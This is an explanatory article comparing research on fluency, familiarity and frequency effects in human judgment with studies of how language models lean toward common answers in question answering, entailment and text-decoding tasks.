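# How language models use fluency, familiarity and frequency when they answer and judge

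## What fluency, familiarity and frequency mean for people and for language models

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, using patterns in the very large body of writing its developers trained it on. Its answers tend to lean towards whatever is common in that writing or easy to predict from it. This often helps, because common answers are often correct, but it can also mislead. Suppose someone asks a model which of these cities is in Chile: Buenos Aires, Lima, Osorno or Rio de Janeiro. The right answer is Osorno, which many readers outside South America will never have heard of. The three wrong options are famous and appear in print far more often than Osorno, frequently in sentences about South America.

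A capable model should get this question right, since the locations of all four cities appear in plenty of text. But training may leave only a weak trace of such a fact, and then the link between "a city in South America" and a famous name can outweigh it. Over many such questions, a model that favors famous names would do well when the answer is famous and miss when it is obscure, whereas a person guessing at random would name each wrong city about equally often. Asking a second model trained on similar text would probably not expose the problem, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

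Psychologists were studying similar effects of fluency, familiarity and frequency in people decades before language models existed, and researchers who work on models have borrowed most of their vocabulary from psychology.

### What psychologists found in people

Processing fluency is the ease that people feel while they read, perceive or remember something. Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013), in *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making*, treat this ease as a cue from which people infer something they cannot observe directly, much as an employer might infer intelligence from school grades. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether ease alone could sway judgments of truth. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones,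 shown in colours that were easier or harder to read against a white background. The students called a statement true more often when it appeared in a highly visible colour, such as blue or red, than in a paler one, such as yellow, even though colour has no bearing on where a city is. The effect was small, and repetition usually affects such judgments much more.

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to believe a statement more if one has encountered it before. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave students 60 plausible claims about politics, sport, the arts and similar subjects, and asked them to rate their confidence in the truth or falsity of each one. Most students were unlikely to know the answers. The students returned twice, at two-week intervals, to rate lists that mixed repeated statements with new ones. Truth ratings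 rose for the repeated statements, both true and false, and stayed flat for the others.

Repetition does not always make statements seem truer to people, however. Unkelbach and Greifeneder describe a later experiment by Dechêne and colleagues in which some participants judged lists that mixed repeated and new statements, while others judged lists of only repeated or only new ones. Repeated statements seemed truer only in the mixed lists. Unkelbach and Greifeneder conclude that people notice ease mainly when it differs from what they expect or from what surrounds it. In their account, a person must also attribute the ease or difficulty to the thing being judged for it to affect the judgment. For example, someone who blames a headache for slow reading would not treat the slowness as a reason to doubt the statement.

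The recognition heuristic is a rule of thumb that if you recognise only one of two objects, you should infer that it scores higher on whatever is in question. In *Models of Ecological Rationality*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) gave 22 students at the University of Chicago pairs of large German cities and asked which had more inhabitants. When students had heard of only one city in a pair, they chose it 90% of the time on average. The rule works only where recognition correlates with the quantity in question, as it does fairly well with city size. It can fail when a city is well known for other reasons. Many of the students in another experiment in the paper believed that Bonn was the largest city in Germany, when it ranked 23rd. They had good reason to have heard of Bonn, because it had been the seat of the West German government for four decades.

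Students who choose the city they recognise might know something else about it. Goldstein and Gigerenzer therefore taught another 21 students that German cities with a major-league football team tend to be large, and that certain familiar cities had no such team. The students still picked the recognised city without a team over an unrecognised one in 273 of 296 cases. Based on results like these, Goldstein and Gigerenzer treat recognition as all-or-none, whereas familiarity comes in degrees. Other psychologists have disputed how completely people ignore further information, and some evidence supports them, since people choose a recognised city over an unrecognised one more often when they recognise it quickly.

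That last finding comes from Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008), in *Fluency Heuristic*, which mainly studied cases where a person recognises both objects. The fluency heuristic says to infer that the object whose name comes to mind faster scores higher. To test whether speed itself could drive the choice, they had 50 students in Basel decide whether each of 134 city names had an even or an odd number of syllables. The students then saw pairs of cities, one of which had appeared in the syllable task, and picked the larger. They chose the city from the syllable task 55% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. The effect was modest, but it came from one trivial encounter with a name that students had heard, or not heard, over a lifetime.

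### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities of each token coming next. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" will get nearly all the probability. To write, the program picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

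The same calculation works on existing text. The model assigns a probability to each token in a sentence, given the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole sentence, or its likelihood. Because every token multiplies the product by a number below 1, long sentences have tiny likelihoods even when they are ordinary. Researchers therefore usually report the mean log probability per token.

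Perplexity turns that mean back into a number that is easier to read. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the text's likelihood is their product, 1/64, or about 0.016. The natural logarithms of the probabilities are −0.693, −1.386, −0.693 and −1.386, with a mean of −1.040. The perplexity is the exponential of 1.040, or about 2.83, which means that the model is on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely ones. A text twice as long with the same pattern of probabilities has a likelihood of only 1/4,096, but its perplexity is still 2.83. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which a text reaches when the model gives every token a probability of 1.

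Researchers call a text fluent for a model when it has a high likelihood, or equivalently a low perplexity, under that model. Fluency in this sense is a measured quantity and doesn't imply a feeling of ease. Anyone with the token probabilities can compute it, even if it doesn't affect what the model writes next. Fluency in people depends on contrast and on what they take to be its source, whereas every text has a perplexity even without a contrast.

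A passage's perplexity depends on the model and on any text that comes before the passage. One cannot directly compare perplexities from models that split text into tokens differently. Some commercial services do not release token probabilities, so researchers who study those models often compute perplexity with a different, openly available model as a stand-in.

### Four quantities that often pass for one

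Hertwig and colleagues distinguished between how large a city is, how often the German-language press mentions it and how quickly people recognise its name. The syllable task then gave people a recent encounter with the name that was unrelated to all three. Work on language models needs the same care because "familiar" can refer to frequency in the training text, popularity in the world, the predictability of a particular wording, or repetition in the prompt, which is the text a user gives the model along with the request.

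Frequency is the number of times a word, a name or a statement occurs in a body of text. The count in the model's own training data matters most, but the developers of most leading models keep that data private, so researchers often count in public collections of text instead. Even with the right data, they have to decide what to count. A search for "Lima" will find mentions of the capital of Peru, a city in Ohio and a kind of bean. A search for sentences that place Lima in Peru will find far fewer results, but they are closer to what a model would need to answer the question about Chile.

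Popularity is how well known a person, place or thing is, and researchers usually measure it by views of its Wikipedia or Wikidata page. It can differ greatly from frequency in the training data. A singer who becomes famous after a developer has finished collecting the data may draw millions of page views but barely appear in it. A little-known village may appear in thousands of documents that hardly anybody reads, because census tables, weather sites and map directories list it automatically.

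Likelihood and perplexity measure how predictable a wording is in its context. "Osorno is a city in Chile" and "Among such cities as Chile has, one is Osorno" state the same fact, but the second will almost certainly have the higher perplexity. A sentence can be predictable even if it never appeared in the training data, because its parts fit together in ordinary ways. "The bus to the airport leaves at twenty past seven" might be an example. A false sentence can also be predictable. "Osorno is a city in Peru" is worded like the correct sentence, and a model that has only weakly learned the fact may give the two nearly the same likelihood.

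Repeating a name in the prompt doesn't change how often it appears in the training data or how many people have heard of it. But if a user mentions Osorno five times before asking a question, the name becomes more probable in the reply, because models readily reuse material from the prompt. Repeating a claim may also make a model more likely to call it true, but that is a separate question that has to be tested with experiments on repetition.

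Fluency, familiarity and frequency usually rise and fall together. Famous cities, for example, get more press and appear in more stock phrases, and users mention them more often. It is therefore easy to measure one of these quantities and draw unsupported conclusions about another. Suppose a researcher sorts questions by the Wikipedia page views of the right answer, which measure popularity, and finds that a model does worse when the answer is obscure. Low frequency in the training data is a likely explanation, but questions about obscure things may also be harder in themselves or more oddly worded. Familiarity broadly means how well an item matches what a person or a model has met before, so readers need to know how a study measured it to interpret the results.

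### Answering a question and judging an answer

Researchers have looked for these effects in models in two roles, the first of which is answering questions. If the model writes freely, the researcher compares its reply with a list of accepted answers, or has a person or another model decide whether the reply is right. If the question offers options, the model may name a letter, or the researcher may compute how likely the model is to continue the question with each option and count the most likely one as its choice.

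This last method involves an easily missed choice between scoring a name by its total probability and averaging per token, which can affect whether a rare name wins. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.01. Another is a rarer name that the model splits into two tokens, the first with probability 0.01 and the second with probability 0.9 given the first. The whole-name probabilities are 0.01 and 0.009, so the single-token name wins narrowly. If the same model probabilities are averaged per token, the two-token name wins easily, with a perplexity of about 10.5 against 100.

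Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model leans toward famous answers. Suppose two models answer 100 questions, half with famous right answers and half with obscure ones. One model misses 15 in each half, and the other misses 2 in the famous half and 28 in the obscure half. Both score 70%, so the difference shows only when the two halves are scored separately.

In the second role, the language model is a model judge, which someone asks to score an answer, say from 1 to 10, or to choose the better of two. Developers use model judges because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Researchers check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ratings or, where the question has a known answer, with the answer key. When the judge compares two answers, they often present the pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever comes first. Agreement with people is a weaker test when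 people may share the weakness under study, because raters who are drawn to smooth prose will agree with a judge that rewards it. A more direct test is to change an answer's wording while keeping its content the same, and check whether the verdict changes.

Predictability affects answering and judging differently. When a model answers, it selects words using its token probabilities, so it is unlikely to produce an answer to which it assigns low probability. When it judges, both answers are already in the prompt, and it produces a verdict, perhaps the single letter A or B. The probability of that letter is a different quantity from the perplexity of answer A. A judge could therefore, in principle, rate a clumsy reply that says Osorno above a polished one that says Lima, and only measurement can show how often a given judge does so.

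## When relying on a familiarity cue is the right policy

By the recognition heuristic, someone who has heard of Lima but not of Osorno should guess that Lima is the larger city. This is sensible, because large cities get into the news more often than small ones. How useful the rule is depends on how often such guesses come out right, which Goldstein and Gigerenzer measure with a simple proportion:

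cue validity = R / (R + W)

A cue's validity is the proportion of the inferences it leads to that are right. Only cases in which the cue points to an answer count, so for recognition these are the pairs in which the person recognises just one of the two cities. If the recognised city is the larger one in 80 of 100 such pairs, the validity is 0.8. Tossing a coin between two options would give 0.5, so a person using a cue with a validity below 0.5 would do better to choose the opposite of what it suggests.

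### How valid the cues are for people

Goldstein and Gigerenzer argue for judging a rule of thumb by how well it fits the environment in which people use it, rather than by how closely it resembles an ideal statistical procedure. They call a rule that fits "ecologically rational". To sample environments where recognition fits, they asked 20 residents of Berlin which names they recognised on ten topics. The validity of recognition averaged 0.95 for the ten largest Indian cities, 0.87 for large French cities and 0.85 for the highest mountains. It was lower, but better than chance, for the longest rivers (0.69), the largest American banks (0.68) and the largest seas (0.64).

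They also traced this validity to newspaper coverage. For 83 German cities, they counted the *Chicago Tribune* articles mentioning each one and asked 67 Chicago residents which cities they had heard of. The number of articles correlated 0.70 with a city's population and 0.79 with the share of residents who recognised it, while recognition and population correlated only 0.60. Recognition thus followed newspaper coverage more closely than population. Essen and Dortmund, for example, are large but get little coverage, and few people recognised them. A language model would probably show the same pattern, since it learns about cities only through text.

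When a person recognises both names, the fluency heuristic applies instead. Hertwig and colleagues timed 160 students in Basel as they decided whether they had heard of various names, and then calculated how often the name they recognised faster belonged to the object that scored higher. They ignored differences under a tenth of a second, which people can hardly detect. This proportion, the validity of fluency, was 0.66 for the populations of American cities, 0.58 for both the revenues of German companies and the record sales of music artists, and between those values for the wealth of athletes and of billionaires. Larger differences in speed were generally more informative.

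In all five domains, fluency was less valid than recognition. Hertwig and colleagues attribute this to how much the objects compared using each cue differ. Recognition separates names a person has met often enough to remember from names they haven't, and the objects in these two groups tend to be very different. Fluency is used to rank objects whose names the person already recognizes, and these are more alike.

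Familiarity is harder to link to truth than to city size. Unkelbach and Greifeneder, drawing on a 2010 paper by Reber and Unkelbach, argue that statements people process easily are mostly true, because the things that make a statement easy to process tend to go with truth. For example, a statement is both easier to process and more likely to be true if the person has heard it from several sources or if it agrees with facts they already know.

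Relying on familiarity works only if most of the statements people encounter are true. Suppose someone reads 100 statements about South America, 80 of them true, and then takes a quiz that mixes them with 100 new statements, half of them true. A statement that feels familiar is true 80% of the time and a new one 50% of the time, so familiarity is a useful cue even if the reader has forgotten where the statements came from. If the original statements had come from a hoaxer's website and only 20 of the 100 were true, familiarity would be a reason for doubt.

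Defenders of relying on fluency have often assumed that it is a valid cue. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, suggest that relying on fluency may be rational because it is a cue to the structure of the environment. Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl (2013) explicitly say that their defence assumes fluency is generally a valid source of information. Hertwig and colleagues found hardly any earlier measurements of its validity, and their own figures are for city sizes and fortunes, so the validity of fluency as a cue to truth is much less certain.

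### When knowing less gives a higher score

Recognition has a further property that sounds like a paradox: people who recognise fewer names can score higher than people who recognise all of them. Goldstein and Gigerenzer derive this from a formula for a test made up of every possible pair from a list of N objects. Suppose a person recognises n of them. Let a be the validity of recognition, and let b be the person's accuracy when they recognise both objects and must use whatever else they know. If they guess when they recognise neither, their expected score is:

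score = [ 2n(N − n)a + (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)b ] / [ N(N − 1) ]

The formula's three terms cover pairs with one recognised object, none and two. Goldstein and Gigerenzer illustrate it with three Parisian sisters who take a test on the 100 largest German cities, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6. The youngest has heard of no German cities and scores 50% by guessing. The eldest has heard of all 100, so she can never use recognition and scores 60%. The middle sister has heard of 50. She can use recognition on about half of the pairs, where she scores 80%. She guesses on about a quarter, scoring 50%, and uses her knowledge on the remaining quarter, scoring 60%, for a total of nearly 68%.

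If a and b stay constant as a person learns more names, the effect appears whenever a is greater than b. It can also appear when they vary, as it did when Goldstein and Gigerenzer simulated a learner who picked up the names of German cities one by one, starting with the best known. The effect is modest in real people. A group of 52 students in Chicago averaged 71.1% on a test about American cities and 71.4% on one about German cities, which is practically a tie but still surprising given how much more they knew about the United States.

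A large language model resembles the eldest sister because it has read about all the large German cities and a great many small ones. Even if it failed to recognise two of the 100 names, only about 4% of the pairs would contain exactly one recognised city, and its score under the formula would be 60.8% instead of 60%. The less-is-more effect therefore gives little reason to expect recognition to help a model on lists like this one, although it might help with much more obscure names. The model could still use a graded cue, such as how often a name appeared in the training text. In people this cue was weaker than recognition, but a model's training may register differences in frequency more finely than a student's memory does, so one would have to measure the cue's validity for the model itself.

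### Combining a popularity cue with knowledge

The eldest sister has a different problem, because she has to weigh familiarity against other knowledge. Suppose a language model answers questions with two options, one more popular than the other. Its knowledge of the particular fact favours the right option 70% of the time, and popularity favours it 80% of the time. Assume too that the two are independent, so that popularity is right equally often whether the model's knowledge is right or wrong.

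If two sources are independent and two options are equally likely to begin with, the correct way to combine the evidence is to add log-odds. If popularity is right 80% of the time, its odds are 4 to 1 and its log-odds are ln 4 = 1.386. A second source that is right 70% of the time has log-odds of 0.847. If both favour the same option, the total is 2.234, which gives that option a 90% chance of being right. If they disagree, the difference is 1.386 − 0.847 = 0.539 in favour of the popular option, which gives it a 63% chance.

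Since 1.386 is greater than 0.847, popularity outweighs the language model's knowledge whenever the two conflict. The model therefore picks the popular option on every question and gets 80% right, as it would if it knew nothing about the facts. Its knowledge affects only how confident it should be. This is still the best policy available, and it is 10 percentage points more accurate than relying on knowledge alone.

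In most countries the best-known city is also the capital, but a quiz-setter who wants difficult questions will ask about Australia, Brazil and Turkey. Suppose the validity of popularity falls to 30% on such a quiz. If the model's weights don't change, it still picks the popular option every time, so its accuracy also falls to 30%, whereas its knowledge alone would still have given 70%. On 49% of the questions (0.7 × 0.7), the model picks the popular but wrong option even though its knowledge favours the right one.

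If a model is right 90% of the time from knowledge alone, that knowledge contributes log-odds of 2.197. This always outweighs popularity when the two conflict, so the change of questions doesn't affect the model's answers.

| Accuracy of knowledge alone | Validity of popularity | Accuracy with both, weights fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 30% | 90% |

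Most models will recall some facts reliably and others less reliably. If half the questions are of the 90% kind and half are of the 70% kind, using popularity raises overall accuracy from 80% to 85% on the ordinary questions and lowers it to 60% on the difficult quiz. The entire loss comes from the facts the model recalls less reliably.

Whether to use the cue at all then depends on how often unusual questions come up. For the model with 70% knowledge, using popularity gains 10 points on an ordinary question and loses 40 on an unusual one. Using it with fixed weights therefore improves the average score as long as fewer than one question in five is unusual. A developer who expects ordinary users could reasonably accept that risk, but not one who expects questions mainly about obscure places.

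The example is simpler than any real system. A language model may not contain separate numbers for knowledge and popularity, and the two are unlikely to be independent, because a model learns both from the same text and usually learns most about popular things.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer produced a small shift of this kind in people. They had 16 residents of Munich compare the populations of American cities once a week for four weeks, so that names they had never heard before gradually became familiar. When one city in a pair had been known to participants before the study and the other had not, they chose the
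previously unknown city 9.6% of the time in the first week and 17.2% in the fourth. Their accuracy on questions repeated from the first week fell from 74.8% to 71.3%. The sample is small and the drop only just passes a one-sided significance test, but the direction fits the theory, because seeing a name in a laboratory makes it familiar whatever the city's size.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

People may call a cue adaptive if it is valid on average in the environment where someone uses it, or if the user gives it more weight where it is valid and less where it isn't. The language model in the example meets the first definition as long as most of its questions are ordinary, but not the second, because it gives the cue the same weight when the questions change. Unkelbach and Greifeneder similarly distinguish how well a cue correlates with the truth from how much weight a person gives it,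 and they use the word "bias" only when the two don't match.

Another experiment by Hertwig and colleagues lets us compare validity and use across domains. They gave 80 students in Berlin pairs of American cities, German companies or music artists, and asked which had the larger population, revenue or sales.

| Domain | Recognition validity | Chose the recognised name | Fluency validity | Chose the faster name |
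|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cities | 0.84 | 91% | 0.67 | 74% |
| German companies | 0.74 | 90% | 0.60 | 63% |
| Music artists | 0.57 | 93% | 0.56 | 68% |

The students chose the recognised name about nine times in ten in every domain, even for music artists, where recognition was only a little better than chance. These percentages overstate how much the students relied on the cues, since a student may choose a recognised city because of something else they know about it. *The limited use of the fluency heuristic* reports evidence from several procedures that people rely on fluency alone only to a limited extent. Although the similar rates across domains suggest that the students gave recognition a fixed weight, people in other experiments have followed it less often where it was a poorer guide.

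The data on cities show some sign that the students relied on fluency more when it was more accurate. When the difference in recognition speed was large, fluency was right 69% of the time and the students followed it 77% of the time. When the difference was small, it was right 56% of the time and they followed it 62% of the time. When the students went against fluency on cities, they were right 59% of the time, while following it on those same pairs would have made them right 41% of the time. Going against fluency helped very little for music artists, where they were right 52% of the time, and slightly reduced their accuracy for companies, where they were right 47% of the time.

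A better test is to change a cue's validity, give people a chance to notice, and then check whether they use it differently on the same kind of question. Unkelbach and Greifeneder describe an experiment by Unkelbach that did this for judgments of truth. People first read a set of statements. They then judged whether other statements, shown in colours that were easy or hard to read, were true, and learned after each judgment whether they had been right. For some people the easy-to-read statements were mostly true, and for the rest the hard-to-read ones were. In the final test every statement appeared in black on white, and half were repeats from the first set. People who had learned that easy-to-read statements were mostly true tended to believe the repeats, as usual, but those who had learned the opposite tended to believe the new statements.

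Because the lesson carried over from colour to repetition, people seem to have learned about ease itself. If the test had used colours again, they could have succeeded by learning that pale text means "true", without changing how they interpreted ease. This is good evidence that people can change the weight they give a fluency cue, and even reverse it, when they get feedback.

People may have no reason to stop relying on recognition if they get no feedback. In the football experiment, Goldstein and Gigerenzer chose the pairs so that the unrecognised city was larger in half of them. Recognition was therefore close to worthless on those pairs, but the students still followed it almost every time. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, and recognition had presumably served them well elsewhere, so it would be unfair to call them irrational for missing a change they had no way to detect.

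An experimenter could adapt Unkelbach's test for a language model by placing different solved examples before the same test questions in the prompt. In one version, the popular option would usually be the right answer to the examples, and in the other it would usually be wrong. If the model chose popular options equally often on the test questions in both versions, its reliance on popularity would be fixed, at least over the length of a prompt. If it chose them less often in the second version, it might be adjusting that reliance to how well popularity predicts the right answer. To rule out a narrower lesson such as "pick the name with fewer page views", the examples and the test questions should vary familiarity in different ways, as Unkelbach's test did for people with colour and repetition. High accuracy on ordinary questions couldn't show whether the reliance is fixed or flexible, because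 both would produce the same answers there.

Neural networks can learn to adjust in roughly this way. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, had a language model write thousands of problems meant to resemble everyday ones, and trained separate networks to solve them. One set involved predicting one number from another, and about 75% of the relationships were straight lines, which mostly sloped upwards. The trained network then learned new relationships from examples, with its parameters fixed. Its mean squared error was 0.53 on rising lines and 0.93 on falling ones, but it reached its lowest error after a similar number of examples, about 13 for rising lines and 14 for falling ones. The network's predictions thus favoured the common case, but examples could still correct them. However, Jagadish and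 colleagues built these networks to model human learning and did not test how a language model weighs a famous name.

### Why more samples do not remove the error

Users often ask a language model the same question several times and take the most common answer. This helps when the model's errors are random, because the wrong answers vary and the right one comes up most often. An error caused by a popularity cue tends to repeat, because the name is just as popular each time the model answers. These errors also all favour the popular option across questions, so testing the model on more questions of the same kind measures its low accuracy more precisely but doesn't improve it.

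Voting can even lower accuracy. If the model with 70% knowledge instead picks its answers at random, in proportion to the odds it has calculated, it gives the popular option 63% of the time when its knowledge and popularity disagree. With 11 samples, the popular option wins the majority in 82% of these conflicts. On ordinary questions, this raises accuracy in conflicts from 53% to 58%. On the difficult quiz, where the popular option is right in only about 16% of conflicts, voting lowers accuracy in them from 41% to 28%. With 101 samples, the popular option would win the majority in more than 99% of conflicts.

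## Experiments on tasks where frequency should not matter

Someone who doesn't know which city is in Chile has to guess, and popularity can be a reasonable guide. Reversing a list of words, or working out whether one sentence follows from another, requires no guessing, because a rule gives the answer, however common or rare it is. Researchers can therefore give a language model the same task twice, once with a common answer and once with a rare one. If the model does better with the common answer, the difference must come from the model, because the rule works equally well for both.

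This design also avoids a problem with factual questions, where obscure subjects may be harder in themselves. Reversing seven words takes the same steps whatever the words are. Experimenters still have to match the two versions in other ways, such as length, because rare words often split into more tokens.

### Inferring one sentence from another

In natural language inference, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. For example, "Apple bought Samsung" entails "Apple owns Samsung", even though both are false. "Google owns YouTube" and "Google bought YouTube" are both true, but the first does not entail the second, because a company can own something it built itself.

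In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found that models confuse what follows from the premise with what they remember. They tested LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B, which were trained only to predict text, and GPT-3.5, which was also trained on instructions and human feedback. Most of their items came from Levy/Holt, a collection of short sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair mention the same two things and differ only in the predicate, which relates one to the other. They used pairs in which the entailment holds in only one direction.

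McKenna and colleagues call the first of two biases the attestation bias. A model with this bias tends to call a hypothesis entailed if its training text probably stated it, regardless of the premise. To find out which hypotheses a model had memorized, they asked it to label each one true, false or unknown. They then replaced the premises with random ones about the same people or things. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but the replacement, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not. Nearly every "yes" was now an error, and the models made this error about twice as often when they had labelled the hypothesis true. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM.

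McKenna and colleagues checked the random premises by hand and found that 9.6% happened to entail the hypothesis, so some of the answers counted as errors were correct. But there is no obvious reason why these accidental entailments would be more common among remembered hypotheses. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered had little effect.

They also replaced the names in the sentences while leaving the entailment intact. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment still holds if the sentences are about a little-known place and oatmeal cookies. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the true entailments with the original names, 75.7% with placeholders such as "location X", 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with very common ones. The other two models also did worse with common names than with rare ones. One possible explanation is that a model that has seen a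 lot of text about Helsinki, none of it about apple exports, treats that absence as evidence that Helsinki doesn't export apples.

The second bias is the relative frequency bias, a tendency to judge that a premise entails a hypothesis when the hypothesis uses a more common predicate. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", and "contains" is much more common than "consists chiefly of". A model could correctly answer "yes" to this pair and "no" to its reverse just by comparing frequencies. McKenna and colleagues could not search the models' training data, so they estimated frequencies from Google's counts of phrases in books. They tested the models with random premises and replaced names with placeholders to keep the models from using remembered facts. When the hypothesis had the more common predicate, wrong "yes" answers were 1.6 times as common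 for LLaMA, 1.8 times for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 times for PaLM. The effect was weaker with the real names, perhaps because the models then relied more on memory.

Comparing word frequencies is often a good way to judge entailment because a general term applies wherever a more specific one does. Everyone who whispers is talking, but most talking isn't whispering, so "talk" has more chances to appear in print. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) compared verb pairs from WordNet, a database that records which words are more general than others, and found that the general verbs were about three times as frequent as the specific ones on average. Relative frequency is therefore a valid cue to entailment, but it has exceptions. For example, "The child ate the berries" entails "The child ingested the berries", even though "ingested" is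 the rarer word.

McKenna and colleagues measured how much each bias affects performance by scoring the items where it points to the right answer separately from those where it points to the wrong one. On their scale, guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 where the attestation bias helped and 10.8 where it hurt. LLaMA fell from 65.5 to 8.1 and PaLM from 79.1 to 31.5. The frequency bias lowered each model's score by about 10 points, and by between 13 and 20 when placeholders replaced names. The two sets of items may also differ in difficulty for other reasons, so the experiments with random premises are better evidence that the biases exist. On RTE-1, an older and more varied collection, the attestation bias lowered PaLM's score by only 3.7 points, but GPT-3.5's by 37.1.

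All three models showed both biases, including the two without instruction training, so McKenna and colleagues attribute the biases to learning to predict text. They warn that when someone asks a model about a legal document or a staff handbook, it may affirm something that appeared in its training data even if the document doesn't support it.

### Whether training on entailment strengthens the frequency bias

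Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task, might remove such a bias. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned four newer models on a collection called Entailment Graphs, whose sentences are often untrue but whose entailments are valid. Remembered facts help little with these examples, but frequency helps a lot. The predicates in the hypothesis are on average nearly six times as common as those in the premise when the premise entails the hypothesis, and less than a third as common when it does not.

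The table gives scores on Levy/Holt before and after fine-tuning, with higher scores meaning that the model separated entailments from non-entailments better.

| Model | Frequency helps: before | after | Frequency misleads: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

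Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models rely more on frequency. The gap between scores on items where frequency helps and items where it misleads widened for every model, and roughly doubled or tripled for the three small ones. But almost all of the widening came from better scores on the items where frequency helps. Scores on the misleading items barely moved, though they should have dropped if the models had only learned to give frequency more weight. The small models may have both learned to rely on frequency and become somewhat better at inference, so that the two changes cancelled out on the misleading items.

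For the largest model, the gap grew only from 13.7 to 15.6 points, which is weak evidence of any change. Cheng and colleagues report similar results after training on two older collections, where the predicates in entailed hypotheses are on average only 2% and 5% more common than those in the premises. This makes it less certain that the models were simply learning a frequency pattern from their new training data. Either way, the fine-tuning helped little on the items where the models were weakest.

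### Decoding and rearranging text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, started from how developers train language models and worked out what errors to expect. A model trained to predict text has to find a probable output given an input. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given the input is proportional to the product of two terms:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

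The first term is how well the output accounts for the input, and the second is how probable the output is in general. If only one output could have produced the input, the first term is zero for all the others and the second makes no difference. But models rarely learn a rule perfectly. They give some probability to outputs that the rule excludes, and the second term can then affect which output the model chooses.

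Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". When a model decodes "a bridge of their bjy", its knowledge of the cipher might make "bjy" 50 times as likely to come from "owl" as from "own". But if "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl" after "a bridge of their", the combined odds are 20 to 1 in favour of "own", the wrong answer. A model with perfect knowledge of the cipher would answer "owl" however strange the sentence.

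McCoy and colleagues tested the prediction with 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less probable versions by swapping some words for unlikely ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled the words of those versions to make very improbable ones. They measured probability with GPT-2, an older model. The table shows how often GPT-4 got each task entirely right when the correct answer was an ordinary sentence and when it was a shuffled one.

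| Task | Ordinary sentence | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

GPT-3.5 also did better when the answer was more probable. In the swapping task, the input is nearly the same text as the answer, so their effects can't be cleanly separated. In the cipher task, McCoy and colleagues confirmed that the coded inputs were about equally improbable for all three kinds of sentence. The effect also appears with single words. When GPT-4 formed words from the initial letters of other words, it was right 76% of the time for the most common words and 67% for the rarest.

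People might also struggle to write a shuffled sentence. In a more telling test, the models had to decode rot-13 versions of ordinary sentences in which one word had been replaced with a similar but unlikely one. The theory predicts that when a model gets this wrong, it will tend to give the ordinary sentence. Both models did so more often than they decoded the altered sentence correctly. GPT-4 turned "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own", and changed "otters" to "others" in a sentence about a plan to collaborate with otters. Random errors would not produce the more common word so regularly.

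If the model knows the rule less well, the second term in the formula should matter more. GPT-4's answers differed from the correct sentence by an average of 68 letter changes in rot-10, compared with about 3 in rot-13, a much more common cipher. Some of the rot-10 answers were famous quotations unrelated to the message, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". But general familiarity doesn't explain every error. In another rare cipher, GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption", which is less common in general but had become more probable because the instructions were about decoding.

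Accuracy also depends on how common the task is, separately from how common the answer is. McCoy and colleagues found over 150 times as many mentions of alphabetical order as of reverse alphabetical order in a large body of text. The better of their two models sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. The difficulty of sorting backwards does not seem to explain this gap, because the same model sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), which are about equally common in text.

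McCoy and colleagues mostly used plain requests. Asking the models to work step by step would have raised the scores. The experiments compared common answers with rare ones, and the paper did not claim that the models were incapable of the tasks. The results therefore don't show the best a model can do at decoding a cipher.

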